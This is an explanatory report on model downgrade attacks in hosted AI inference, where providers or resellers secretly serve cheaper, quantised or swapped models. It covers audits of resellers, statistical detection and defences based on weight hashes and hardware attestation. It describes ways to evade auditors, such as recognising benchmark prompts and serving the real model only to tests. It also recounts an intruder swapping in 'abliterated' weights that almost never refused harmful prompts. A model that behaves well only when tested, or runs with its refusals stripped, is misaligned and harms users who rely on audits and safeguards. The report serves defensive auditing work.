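# Model downgrade attacks on hosted AI inference, and binding execution to hardware attestation as a defence

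## What is bought in hosted inference, and the cryptographic tools used to check it

Hosted inference is the sale of answers from an AI model that runs on another company's computers. The customer's program sends a prompt to the provider's application programming interface (API), the provider's machines run the model on it (the inference step), and the API returns the answer. The provider charges for the amount of text sent and returned, at a rate that depends on which model the customer requested. In a model downgrade attack, the provider serves a cheaper or weaker model than the one it advertises and bills for, without telling the customer. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for an operator who charges for a 70-billion-parameter model but answers with an 8-billion-parameter one.

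Customers rent even models that anyone may download, because running them takes a lot of hardware. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites the official deployment guide for Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, in which the smallest setup for long prompts has 16 data-centre GPUs. Customers who rent cannot look inside the machine, so they can check it only by studying the answers for signs of a swap or by demanding evidence about the computation, in the form of a statement signed by the hardware or a mathematical proof.

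### One request, from customer to GPU and back

To get an answer from Llama 3.3 70B, a model published by Meta, a customer's program sends a short structured message with the model's name, the text of the conversation and perhaps some settings. The message often goes first to a router, a company that sells access to many providers through one API. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the router by default compares the companies that offer the model on effective price, speed, reliability and a few other measures. It then picks one at random for each request, with weights that send most of the traffic to the companies near the top. Follow-up messages in a conversation stay with the same provider for a while, but two unrelated requests a minute apart can easily go to different companies' machines.

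The provider's serving program arranges the conversation in the model's input layout and splits it into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes and generates. The GPU, which holds the model in its memory, computes a score for every possible next token. The program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. It then converts the tokens back into text and returns the text in a reply with the token counts for the bill and a field named "model".

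The operator chooses what that field contains. According to the manual of vLLM, an open-source serving program, the operator sets the name with the option `--served-model-name`, and the server uses the name or path of the loaded model only if the option is left out. The option has legitimate uses, such as replacing a file path with a readable product name. But an operator can also load an 8-billion-parameter model and set the option to the name of the 70-billion-parameter one, and every reply will then carry the larger model's name. Nothing ties the field to the model weights in the GPU's memory, and Wu and colleagues describe model names in hosted APIs as "claims rather than cryptographic attestations".

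A swap can also happen at the router. *KBF* (2026), a paper on auditing resellers, points out that the reseller controls which endpoint answers each request. A dishonest reseller can therefore swap the model even if the provider behind it is honest, and the customer, who sees only the reseller's reply, has no direct way to tell.

### What "the same model" can mean

To call a model the wrong one, a customer needs a definition of the right one, and that is less simple than it looks.

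A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer fixed in training. The parameter count is the number of weights, and it determines much of the cost of running the model. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, while 8 billion take up 16. Numerical precision is the number of bits per weight and their format. According to OpenRouter, most language models today use a 16-bit format, FP16 or BF16. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4, which reduces the 140 gigabytes to about 70 or 35 but can change the model's answers. OpenRouter's customers can restrict a request to providers that serve a given precision, although the listed values include "unknown".

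If the developer has published the model's weights (open weights), anyone with enough hardware can run a reference copy and compare its outputs with the hosted service's. Customers of a closed-weights model, whose developer keeps the weights private, have no copy to run and can at best compare against the developer's own service.

The answer depends on more than the weights. The tokenizer determines how text is split into tokens, and the chat template adds markers that let the model distinguish the operator's instructions from the user's. Sampling settings control how the program picks tokens from the model's scores. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, cutoffs exclude the least likely ones, and penalties lower the scores of tokens already in the answer. The serving software can also change the scores slightly, because GPUs round their sums and the result can depend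 on the order of additions. vLLM has separate options for the tokenizer, the template, the number format, the quantisation method, the version of the weights and the maximum prompt length, and an operator can change any of them without changing the advertised model name.

Even honest providers differ on these points. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran two small open models on their own machines and compared the outputs with those of commercial services on 100 prompts, always selecting the highest-scoring token. The outputs never matched exactly, likely because of variation in GPU arithmetic and differences in the providers' software. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026), a method for detecting substitution from text, tests whether an endpoint fits any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations instead of a single reference. The configurations have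 different temperatures, cutoffs, penalties, default instructions and precisions. The company included penalties because it had found that the model developer's own service applied one.

Wu and colleagues write the advertised claim as a list, C = (m, ν, q, φ, E), where m is the model family, ν the version, q the precision, φ the sampling and serving settings, and E the behaviour of the API, such as the format in which the model calls outside tools. The list is a convenient way to separate three meanings of "the same model":

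- Same weights: m and ν match. The provider started from the right published version, and may have rounded it.
- Same precision: q matches as well, so the numbers that enter the computation are the advertised ones.
- Same whole configuration: φ and E match too.

Researchers disagree about when serving a lower-precision model is dishonest. Cai and colleagues count an 8-bit version sold as the original as a substitute. *API-TAIL* counts an endpoint as honest if it advertises 16-bit or 8-bit weights or states no precision, and puts only 4-bit endpoints in a separate category. A provider that serves 8-bit weights without disclosing it is therefore dishonest by the first standard but can count as honest by the second. It seems right to judge providers by what they advertise. Serving 8-bit weights advertised as 16-bit is a downgrade. The case is harder to judge when the provider states no precision,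 so a customer who cares about precision would do well to get it in writing.

### The downgrade attack and its look-alikes

The cheaper model in a downgrade attack can be a smaller member of the same family, an older release, a quantised copy or a model from another developer. In partial substitution, the provider sends only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model. This saves less money, but most answers still come from the promised model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls partial substitution "dilution".

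Four other events can look much the same from the customer's side.

With disclosed routing, a different model answers and the customer knows it. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* lets a customer list several models in order of preference. If the first returns an error, for example because of downtime or an over-long prompt, the next one answers. The reply includes the name of the model that answered, and the customer pays that model's price. OpenRouter also has an automatic mode, where the router chooses a model for each prompt and includes its name in the reply. The customer still has to trust that the name is correct, but is not deceived if it is.

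A silent version update moves the same product name to newer weights. An operator can cause one almost by accident, because vLLM uses the default version if none is specified, and a restart may then load a change that the publisher made the week before. The new version may be better and cost just as much to run, but the change is still a problem for a researcher who needs to repeat an experiment.

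In a serving bug, the provider runs the correct weights, but the surrounding software has a fault, such as a bad template or a broken GPU routine. Quality drops, as it does in a downgrade, but the provider saves nothing.

Finally, an intruder may have replaced the weights, making the provider a victim along with its customers. The intruder could be a hacker or the owner of a data centre where the provider rents machines, and may be more interested in changing the model's behaviour than in cutting costs. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference on protected hardware, designs its system to guard against a host that changes the contents of the disk after the provider has checked them.

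Some cases are hard to classify. Cai and colleagues mention a provider that diverts requests to a less busy model when the requested one is overloaded. The motive may be harmless, but this fits the definition of a downgrade if the substitute is weaker and the provider charges the same price without telling the customer. Text-based tests cannot resolve such cases because, as Wu and colleagues write, they can show that an endpoint behaves differently from a reference but cannot establish which component changed or whether anyone intended the change.

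Evidence about the computation does not reveal motives either, but it groups the cases differently. A check that particular weights ran would detect a silent update or an intruder's swap as well as a downgrade. It could miss a serving bug, because faulty software can still run the right weights.

### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

Such checks rest on a handful of standard tools from cryptography.

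A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A customer who downloads a model and computes the same hash that the provider published can conclude that they have the same file.

A Merkle tree hashes a large file so that anyone can check a small piece of it without reading the rest. Tinfoil uses one for model weights. The software cuts the file into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes groups of those hashes until a single root hash remains. A 140-gigabyte set of weights has about 34 million blocks. With 128 hashes to a group, four rounds of grouping reach the root, and the whole tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the file (32 bytes for every 4,096). When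 a server reads a block from disk, it can recompute the few hashes on the path from that block to the root and refuse the block if the result doesn't match the expected root.

The owner of a digital signature key signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft internet standard, applies this to single answers. The program that ran the model signs an inference receipt, a record containing separate hashes of the model, the prompt and the answer.

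A nonce is a random number that the verifier has never used before. If a customer sends one with a request for evidence, and the signed evidence contains it, the provider must have signed that evidence after receiving the request.

A commitment is a short value that fixes something in advance, so that its author cannot change it later without detection. A weight commitment is a hash, often a Merkle root, that fixes one exact set of model weights. It works for closed models too, since the developer can publish the hash and keep the weights private. In that case, a matching hash shows only that today's model is the one the developer committed to, and the customer has no independent way to find out what that model is. A quantised file has a different hash from the original, but a serving program can also load the original file and round the weights as it moves them to the GPU. The file then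 matches its commitment although the computation uses fewer bits, so the evidence has to cover the software's settings as well.

Even with all of these tools, a provider can publish a correct hash and sign a false statement. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a machine whose memory the host's software cannot read or change, is meant to prevent this. Intel and AMD processors can enclose a whole virtual machine in a TEE, and Nvidia has extended the protection to its recent data-centre GPUs, so that large models can run inside. The hardware or its firmware records a hash of the software that starts up there (the measurement) and signs a report of it (the attestation quote) with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer then has to trust the manufacturer instead of the provider. The protection slows inference somewhat, though not much on a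 busy server. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 with 64 simultaneous requests, output fell by about 3%.

### The three links of a full proof

To show that an answer came from the advertised model, a provider has to establish that the machine loaded that model's weights, that those weights produced the answer, and that the evidence is fresh and genuine. Any one of these can be false even when the other two are true.

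A provider could run the 70-billion-parameter model on a single protected machine, show that machine's quote to every customer who asks, and send the paying traffic to cheaper machines. The quote would correctly identify the weights on the protected machine, but it would not show which weights produced the customers' answers. Conversely, a signed receipt that covers the prompt and the answer but omits the weights shows only that some program inside a TEE produced the text. *AIR v1* therefore puts the model's hash and the hashes of the prompt and answer into the same signed record.

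According to the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, a research group that works on auditing open models, a client cannot currently check whether the provider used the claimed weights, whether it altered the decoding (the step that picks tokens from the scores), or whether anyone changed the reply afterwards. Tampered decoding can give the wrong answer even with the right weights. How much the evidence must cover depends on what the customer means by "the same model". If the customer means the same whole configuration, the evidence must include the tokenizer, the template, the serving software and the sampling settings for that request.

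Freshness matters because a provider could obtain a valid quote, load a cheaper model and go on showing the old quote. A nonce prevents this for the evidence that contains it. To judge whether the evidence is genuine, the customer has to check that the signing key belongs to real hardware and that the manufacturer has not revoked it. Even then, an attacker who has extracted a valid key from one chip can sign whatever measurements and hashes the customer expects.

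## How a provider serves a cheaper model, and the recorded cases

A provider can cut the cost of each answer in several ways, most of which leave the reply looking normal. In April 2025, Cai and colleagues described four attack scenarios: serving a quantised copy of the model, randomly sending some requests to a substitute model, serving the advertised model only when a request looks like a test, and withholding technical details that an auditor could use. They designed the scenarios to test detection methods, so the scenarios illustrate what a dishonest provider could do but are not evidence that companies do it.

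### Forms of downgrade

The most direct downgrade is to serve a smaller model from the same family, such as Llama 3.1 70B in place of Llama 3.1 405B. This saves the provider a lot of money, but customers who ask hard questions may notice the difference.

A quantised copy usually saves less and is harder to notice. When Cai and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the original scored 78.2% and an 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Quantisation can lower the scores of smaller models more. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, while the 70B model's score hardly changed.

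A provider may serve an older release because it is cheaper to buy from an upstream supplier, or because the provider never installed the new one. A provider can also limit how much working a reasoning model writes out before it answers, or switch to a version that skips the working.

A provider can serve the right weights but shorten the context, the amount of text the model takes into account. The GPU stores intermediate results for every token of every open conversation, so a lower limit lets the same machine serve more customers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan et al., 2026) uses the term "silent truncation" for a gateway dropping part of the conversation or the answer at its own hidden limit. Whether this counts as a downgrade depends on whether the customer bought the weights or the whole configuration. Truncation can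 make the service useless for some tasks, such as reviewing a contract when the model receives only the second half.

Cai and colleagues write the output of partial substitution, which *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) calls mixed routing, as a mixture of two distributions:

P_mixed(y|x) = p · P_spec(y|x) + (1 − p) · P_alt(y|x)

Here P_spec(y|x) is the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, P_alt(y|x) is the same probability for the substitute, and p is the share of requests that the provider sends to the advertised model. At p = 0.9, one request in ten goes to the substitute. As p approaches 1, the mixture becomes harder to distinguish from honest service, but the provider saves less. A careful provider could also raise p whenever it suspects an audit, for example when the same prompt arrives repeatedly.

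The provider can also serve the advertised model only for requests that look like tests. Public benchmarks have fixed questions, so a program can compare each incoming prompt with a stored list, either by exact match or by similarity of meaning. It sends matching prompts to the advertised model, or returns answers saved from that model earlier, and sends all other prompts to the substitute. The provider can return the advertised model's token probabilities with those answers too. An auditor who relies on well-known questions would then measure a model that ordinary customers don't get.

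Finally, a provider can make a cheaper model harder to detect by disclosing less. If it hides the sampling temperature, it can blame a poor benchmark score on a high temperature. Several large providers removed or restricted an option for adjusting token scores after researchers showed that it let outsiders reconstruct the model's full scores. They had a good reason, because the scores reveal proprietary information about the model. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence of cheating, even though it makes cheating easier to hide.

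### What the provider saves

The memory that the weights need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A provider normally keeps all the weights in GPU memory, so dividing by the capacity of one GPU and rounding up gives the smallest number of GPUs that can hold them. For GPUs with 80 GB each:

| Model served | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | GPUs needed for weights alone |
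|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters | 16 | 810 GB | 11 |
| 405 billion parameters | 8 | 405 GB | 6 |
| 405 billion parameters | 4 | about 203 GB | 3 |
| 70 billion parameters | 16 | 140 GB | 2 |
| 8 billion parameters | 16 | 16 GB | 1 |

An 8-bit copy cuts the number of GPUs needed nearly in half, and a 4-bit copy cuts it by almost three quarters. If a provider pays the same rent for every GPU, the hardware cost of running one copy falls in the same proportion.

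These are minimum figures. Eleven GPUs have 880 GB, which leaves a total of 70 GB for all open conversations and the serving software, and a busy service would probably need more. Providers also tend to rent GPUs in servers of eight. The 16-bit version then takes two servers and the 8-bit version takes one, so the ratio in practice is two to one.

Memory is only part of the cost of an answer. A provider whose GPUs are always busy spreads the rent over many more answers than one whose GPUs sit idle half the time. The amount of computation matters too, and it does not always follow the parameter count. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, while the smaller active count gives a better idea of the computation.

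Partial substitution saves less than a reader might infer from the table, because the provider has to keep both models loaded. If a provider runs ten copies of the 405-billion-parameter model on 110 GPUs and diverts a fifth of the traffic to the 70-billion-parameter model, it can shut down two large copies and free 22 GPUs. Assuming the number of GPUs needed is proportional to the parameter count, the smaller model needs about four to serve the diverted traffic, for a net saving of 18 GPUs, or 16%. A provider with a single large copy would save nothing, since it still needs all 11 GPUs for the remaining requests.

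A reseller, which has no GPUs to free up, saves the difference between the two models' wholesale prices. In March 2026, *KBF* recorded OpenRouter prices of $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, $3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5 cents for the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. A reseller that bills for Opus but buys Sonnet cuts its costs by 40%. Buying Qwen instead cuts them by 99% for input tokens and slightly more for output tokens. Whether cheating is profitable also depends on the chance of getting caught and the penalty.

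### A confirmed swap, by an intruder

In the best-documented recent case, the provider was a victim. Prime Intellect sells inference and computing time. Its security advisory, *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, describes how an unauthorised party replaced the model on one deployment behind the company's endpoint for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a large open model. The replacement answered every request that reached that deployment from 01:24 UTC on 8 November to 06:35 UTC on 10 November, a little over 53 hours.

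The intruder used publicly available "abliterated" weights, a copy of the same model that someone had modified to reduce or remove its refusals of harmful requests. The chat template, the tokenizer and the serving configuration stayed as they were. Prime Intellect later tested the modified weights and found no change on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, or on τ-bench, which tests how well a model works with tools and users. Refusals almost disappeared on three sets of harmful prompts:

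| Test | Refusals by the original model | Refusals by the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The company contacted the affected customers and advised those who relied on the model's refusals to review their outputs from the period. It keeps no request logs, so its investigators worked from the disks and memory of the machines involved, process-level records of the intruder's sessions, and recovered versions of a proxy program the intruder had used. They found no evidence that anyone had recorded prompts or answers, or reached other models or clusters. This is the company's own account, published on 19 November while the investigation was still under way. It does not explain how the intruder got in or how the company discovered the swap.

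The replacement was the same size as the original, so the swap saved nobody money. But customers got a model that was weaker in one respect, which the usual capability tests would have missed. A few harmful prompts sent during those two days would have exposed the change. A weight commitment would have detected it without anyone having to guess which behaviour had changed, because the modified file has a different hash, but the check would have to run somewhere the intruder could not tamper with.

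### Audits of resellers

Most of the evidence about possible cheating for profit comes from outside auditors who bought access through unofficial resellers and compared the answers with those of the official service. These auditors never saw the machines, so their evidence is of a different kind from Prime Intellect's.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell closed models in places where the developer does not offer them, without documenting where their access comes from. The researchers started with papers from two 2024 conferences that had published code. Of 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched other public code for the services' addresses and identified 17 services, used in 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15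 of the services.

The team bought access to eight models from each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all. They tested each endpoint with a fingerprinting tool, which sends chosen questions and finds the closest match among known models. Eleven endpoints (45.8%) matched a model other than the advertised one, and three more matched the right model poorly. In a trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions.

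Several of the eleven mismatches look like downgrades. One service charged 9% above the official price for a GPT-4o-mini that resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. At two services, the model sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model resembled its non-reasoning counterpart. But in four mismatches, the model appeared to be larger or newer than the one ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has little reason to supply a better model, so these mismatches may be due to errors by the tool or careless routing.

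At two services, GPT-5's answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, yet their accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 points below that of the official service. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a swap to such a small model should have lowered accuracy far more. The tool may have detected a real difference but named the wrong model.

All three resellers of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test, but their accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% for the official service. The researchers suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. If so, customers received the advertised weights but much worse performance than they paid for.

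Lin and colleagues audited ten commercial gateways with 55 test questions and trained a classifier to recognise each model from the form and correctness of its answers. The classifier recognised 97% of the official GPT-5 service's answers as GPT-5. Among the nine gateways that offered the model, the share was between 71% and 97% for six, and 48%, 35% and 13% for the other three. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* warns that a low share does not prove a swap, because added instructions or different sampling settings can also change the answers. However, a small change in settings seems unlikely to bring the share down to 13%.

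The same team tested for truncation with a 25-turn conversation that gave the model an identity and a user preference, changed the preference midway and asked for both at the end. The official GPT-4o service passed all three checkpoints in each of five runs. One gateway passed the first checkpoint in three runs, the second in one and the third in two, which could mean either a shortened context or a weaker model. Another gateway charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its published prices and token counts implied, although 90% of its answers matched the advertised model. A check for downgrading can miss overbilling, and vice versa.

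A third audit, in *KBF*, used obscure factual questions that a particular model answers consistently, whether rightly or wrongly. It flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. Six of the seven were Claude endpoints, and none of the six GPT-5.4 endpoints was flagged. On one platform, 48% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers differed from the stored reference answers, while the reference service itself gave inconsistent answers only 4% of the time.

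Seven platforms sold the same Claude models at a low and a higher price. The audit flagged the cheaper version of Opus on five of them and the more expensive version on one. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy across their 24 endpoints. The two results are compatible because the audit compared prices within each platform, while Zhang and colleagues compared them across services and models. Customers still can't assume that a reseller is honest because it charges more.

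The researchers chose unofficial or little-known services, often selling closed models at a discount, and tested them over short periods. The 46% and 25% figures are therefore not estimates of the share of all hosted inference that is fake, and they provide little evidence about large cloud companies or established providers of open models.

### Differences between providers of one open model

Many companies legitimately serve the same open model. Li and colleagues examined data from late 2025 and found that 24 of 29 providers served at least one DeepSeek model. Prices for popular models mostly stayed close to the developer's own, but speed and maximum context length varied widely. Several of the researchers work for the company whose routing service supplied the data, and that company has an interest in showing that the choice of provider matters.

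Lower precision explains some of the variation in quality. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Six had labels such as "FP8", "Turbo" or "Fast". On average, these scored 5.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 9 points lower on another than the 13 endpoints that the researchers classed as 16-bit. The paper gives two different values for the largest gap, 9.5 and 12.5 points, so its figures are best treated as approximate. Because all six cheaper variants carried distinguishing labels, the comparison does not establish whether any provider sold one under a false description, although the paper presents the result as a way to detect undisclosed quantisation.

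Serving software can produce gaps of similar size even when the weights are the same. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same models on several serving programs. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 16.6 percentage points higher on a set of grade-school mathematics problems with the best program than with the worst. An auditor who saw that gap between two companies could easily suspect that one was serving a smaller model.

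Developers of open models have run into the same difficulty. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, by Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, describes frequent reports of odd benchmark scores. Moonshot traced a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings. It then found widespread differences between its own service and those of other companies, and published a set of tests that customers and providers can run. An engineer who ran an earlier version of these tests on the serving program vLLM had problems with Kimi K2's tool calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends fixing them by using copies of the model with updated chat templates. Someone who judged only by the failed tool calls might have accused an honest provider of serving a cheaper model.

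### Disclosed replacements

Some companies announce that a different model may answer a request. Anthropic does this for Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 for dangerous subjects. According to Anthropic's billing guide, the company released Fable 5 with a fallback to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 on topics related to biology and cybersecurity. It also changed its billing so that customers "don't incur token costs in most cases of Fable 5 fallback".

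The arrangement has changed since the launch. In an August 2026 update on its biology safeguards, Anthropic says that Opus 5 now takes over flagged biology requests. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can also fall back to Opus 4.8 on risky cybersecurity requests, according to Anthropic's help pages. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text the customer never typed can trigger a switch to another model.

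Anthropic describes the fallback from Fable as visible, but how easily customers can see it depends on the product. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry and left the answer unmarked. Evaluators who wanted Fable's own score had to search the logs and separate out the tasks Opus had answered. Through the API, a flagged request returned a refusal unless the customer had turned on the fallback. This is disclosed routing, not a downgrade attack, but someone who collected only the answers could still credit them to the wrong model.

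DeepSeek went further and retired a model. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that the smaller V4.1-Flash would answer every request that still named V4-Pro, starting the Monday after V4.1-Flash's release. DeepSeek announced the change, lowered the price and claims that the new model is better at coding and agent tasks, so a customer has grounds for complaint only if the new model does worse on a particular task.

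### Labels, terms and the question of intent

A precision label often gives customers little to hold a provider to. "FP8" names a number format but doesn't specify which parts of the model the provider rounded or how. "Turbo" and "Fast" do not even name a format, and some providers give no label at all. The French government's platform for comparing chatbots tries to use full-precision or high-quality quantised models, but *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the platform, cautions that some providers, notably through OpenRouter, may serve 8-bit or lower versions without explicitly disclosing it. In a forum discussion titled *Kimi vendor verifier*, the operator of the gateway Glama wrote, without giving evidence or naming a provider, that it had removed all third-party providers because some were "obviously lying about their quantization".

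The written terms give resellers' customers little more to rely on. Lin and colleagues read the public documentation, pricing pages and policies of the gateways they tested and found no explicit disclosure of substitution or truncation. Many shadow APIs publish no terms of service at all, according to Zhang and colleagues, and the official developers prohibit reselling access. Some third-party services now display a "model verification passed" badge that customers cannot verify.

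None of these audits proves deliberate fraud. Zhang and colleagues call an endpoint's claim deceptive if its fingerprint matches a different model, but state that this does not establish the operator's intent. They did not contact the resellers, in case that changed the resellers' behaviour, so the operators have not given their side. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible causes of the same pattern. An investigator would need the routing rules or the bills from upstream suppliers to tell these causes apart, and outside auditors had neither.

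The price tiers in *KBF* are probably the most suggestive evidence of a commercial motive. A random fault should not affect the cheap version of a model more often than the expensive one on the same platform. However, a platform may buy its two tiers from different suppliers, and a supplier unknown to both its customers and the auditors may have swapped the model.

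## What can and cannot be inferred from outputs

A customer can almost never detect a downgrade from a single answer. In an experiment by Chan and colleagues, answers from an 8-billion-parameter model even fooled a quality judge. But a customer who collects a few hundred answers can usually tell that a provider has switched to a different model, and can sometimes detect a provider that diverts only a tenth of its requests. The argument that customers need evidence about the computation because they cannot detect a downgrade from the answers is therefore too strong as a general claim. Rounding the same weights to 8 bits is much harder to detect, though, and a provider that recognises the test prompts can defeat any test based on answers.

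### Why one answer proves little

Serving programs normally pick tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The advertised model may therefore give a poor answer by chance, and a substitute may give a good one, since a small model handles many everyday questions as well as a large one does.

Customers can try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the program always pick the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). The output can still vary, because rounding differences in the GPU sometimes change which token scores highest. In tests for *BlockLock* (2026), a method for making outputs reproducible, Qwen3-8B received the same prompt repeatedly on an Nvidia H100, one request at a time. At the 280th token, one score came out as 24.5 instead of 24.625, which put a competing token ahead and changed the rest of the text.

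Busy servers add to the variation by batching several customers' requests. With ordinary batching, which pads the requests to equal length, agreement between output sequences in the *BlockLock* tests was only about 53%. The researchers raised it to 100% by restricting the GPU routines and fixing the shape of the batches. A provider could therefore make its outputs reproducible, but if it hasn't, a mismatch is not evidence that it swapped the model.

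Hardware, numerical precision and caching can also make honest providers' outputs differ. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) summarises earlier work reporting that greedy outputs can change with the type of GPU and the precision used. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) noted that one of the nine companies they audited disclosed "semantic caching", which reuses a stored answer when a new prompt is similar enough to an old one. A customer who sends such a service the same prompt twenty times may get the same answer each time.

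Asking the model what it is doesn't help. Cai and colleagues put identity questions to four open models and their 8-bit copies, 500 times each. At best, the answers gave the model family and the developer. Fewer than 5% of attempts to learn the parameter count or precision succeeded, and the models often refused or made up a figure. An operator can also choose the name a model gives by adding a hidden instruction. When the researchers told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, the models generally repeated this claim.

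### How many answers are needed

A larger sample reveals more, because a model's habits show up in how often it gives each kind of answer. With P for the distribution of the advertised model's answers, Q for the substitute's and r = 1 − p for the diverted fraction of requests, the earlier mixture formula becomes

M = (1 − r)P + rQ, so M − P = r(Q − P).

If the provider diverts a fraction r of requests to a substitute model, the measured difference from honest service is r times the full gap between the two models. For example, diverting one request in ten makes a gap in accuracy appear a tenth as large.

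The number of queries needed grows as 1/r² because of random noise. The noise in an average of n answers is proportional to 1/√n, so the auditor needs a hundred times as many answers to detect a gap one-tenth the size.

The auditor can do much better if the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the advertised model almost never gives. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calls such answers "tells". Suppose a fraction q of the substitute's answers are tells. The chance that none appears in m queries is (1 − rq)^m, which is at most e^(−rqm). To keep the chance of missing the substitution below δ, the auditor needs about

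m = ln(1/δ) / (rq)

queries, which grows only as 1/r. The table compares the two situations for a 5% chance of missing the substitution and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The first row uses the MMLU exam scores that Cai and colleagues measured for Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B, and assumes that the auditor knows the 70B model's true accuracy. The second row assumes that 40% of the substitute's answers are tells.

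| Evidence | Queries at r = 1 | Queries at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 78.2% for the advertised model, 62.8% for the substitute | about 90 | about 8,000 |
| Tells in 40% of the substitute's answers, almost none from the advertised model | 8 | 75 |

For a test of 75 queries, "almost none" means that a tell occurs in fewer than one honest answer in 1,500. Otherwise, false alarms will exceed 5%. The auditor can only establish this by collecting many honest answers beforehand. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calculates that 3,000 honest answers support a test of at most 50 queries, and 10,000 support at most 166. If tells also occur at some fixed rate in honest answers, the auditor has to compare two rates, and the number of queries needed returns to 1/r².

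The same paper measured this on 17 commercial and open models using prompts for short strings of random digits, because each model's digits have characteristic biases. For typical pairs of distinct models, the number of queries needed to rank a diluted batch as more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time followed the 1/r pattern: about 8 at r = 0.4, 16 at 0.2, 32 at 0.1 and 64 at 0.05.

Deciding whether to accuse a provider is harder than ranking batches, though. A practical version of the test, with 80 queries and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, detected 30% substitution 85% of the time but 10% substitution only 30% of the time. Those figures also exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs, which the researchers set aside because the test could hardly distinguish the two models. Many of these pairs were closely related models, such as two sizes of Qwen3, and a provider trying to avoid detection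 might well substitute one for the other.

### Comparing the answers with a reference copy

For an open model, the auditor can run a reference copy to generate as many answers as needed and compare them with the provider's. Gao and colleagues turned this comparison into a formal statistical test in 2024. In their main experiments, they used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source.

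The software lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token. It averages this count over pairs of reference answers, over pairs of API answers, and over mixed pairs with one of each. The test statistic is

D = (average within the reference) + (average within the API) − 2 × (average of the mixed pairs).

D is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution, and larger if answers resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. To find out how large D can get by chance, the auditor computes it many times for two sets of reference answers, and flags the API if the D for its answers is higher than 95% of those values.

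In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models (power is the probability of detecting a real difference). Whole-model swaps were easier to detect. Customers of a text-only API usually have to compare characters instead of tokens. When the researchers did this, they still detected every swap except some between Llama models. The test distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B 75% of the time.

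Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit reference, and 11 of the 31 did. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, its answers to a given prompt were unusually alike, which a different sampling setting could also cause. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose audited endpoints all passed.

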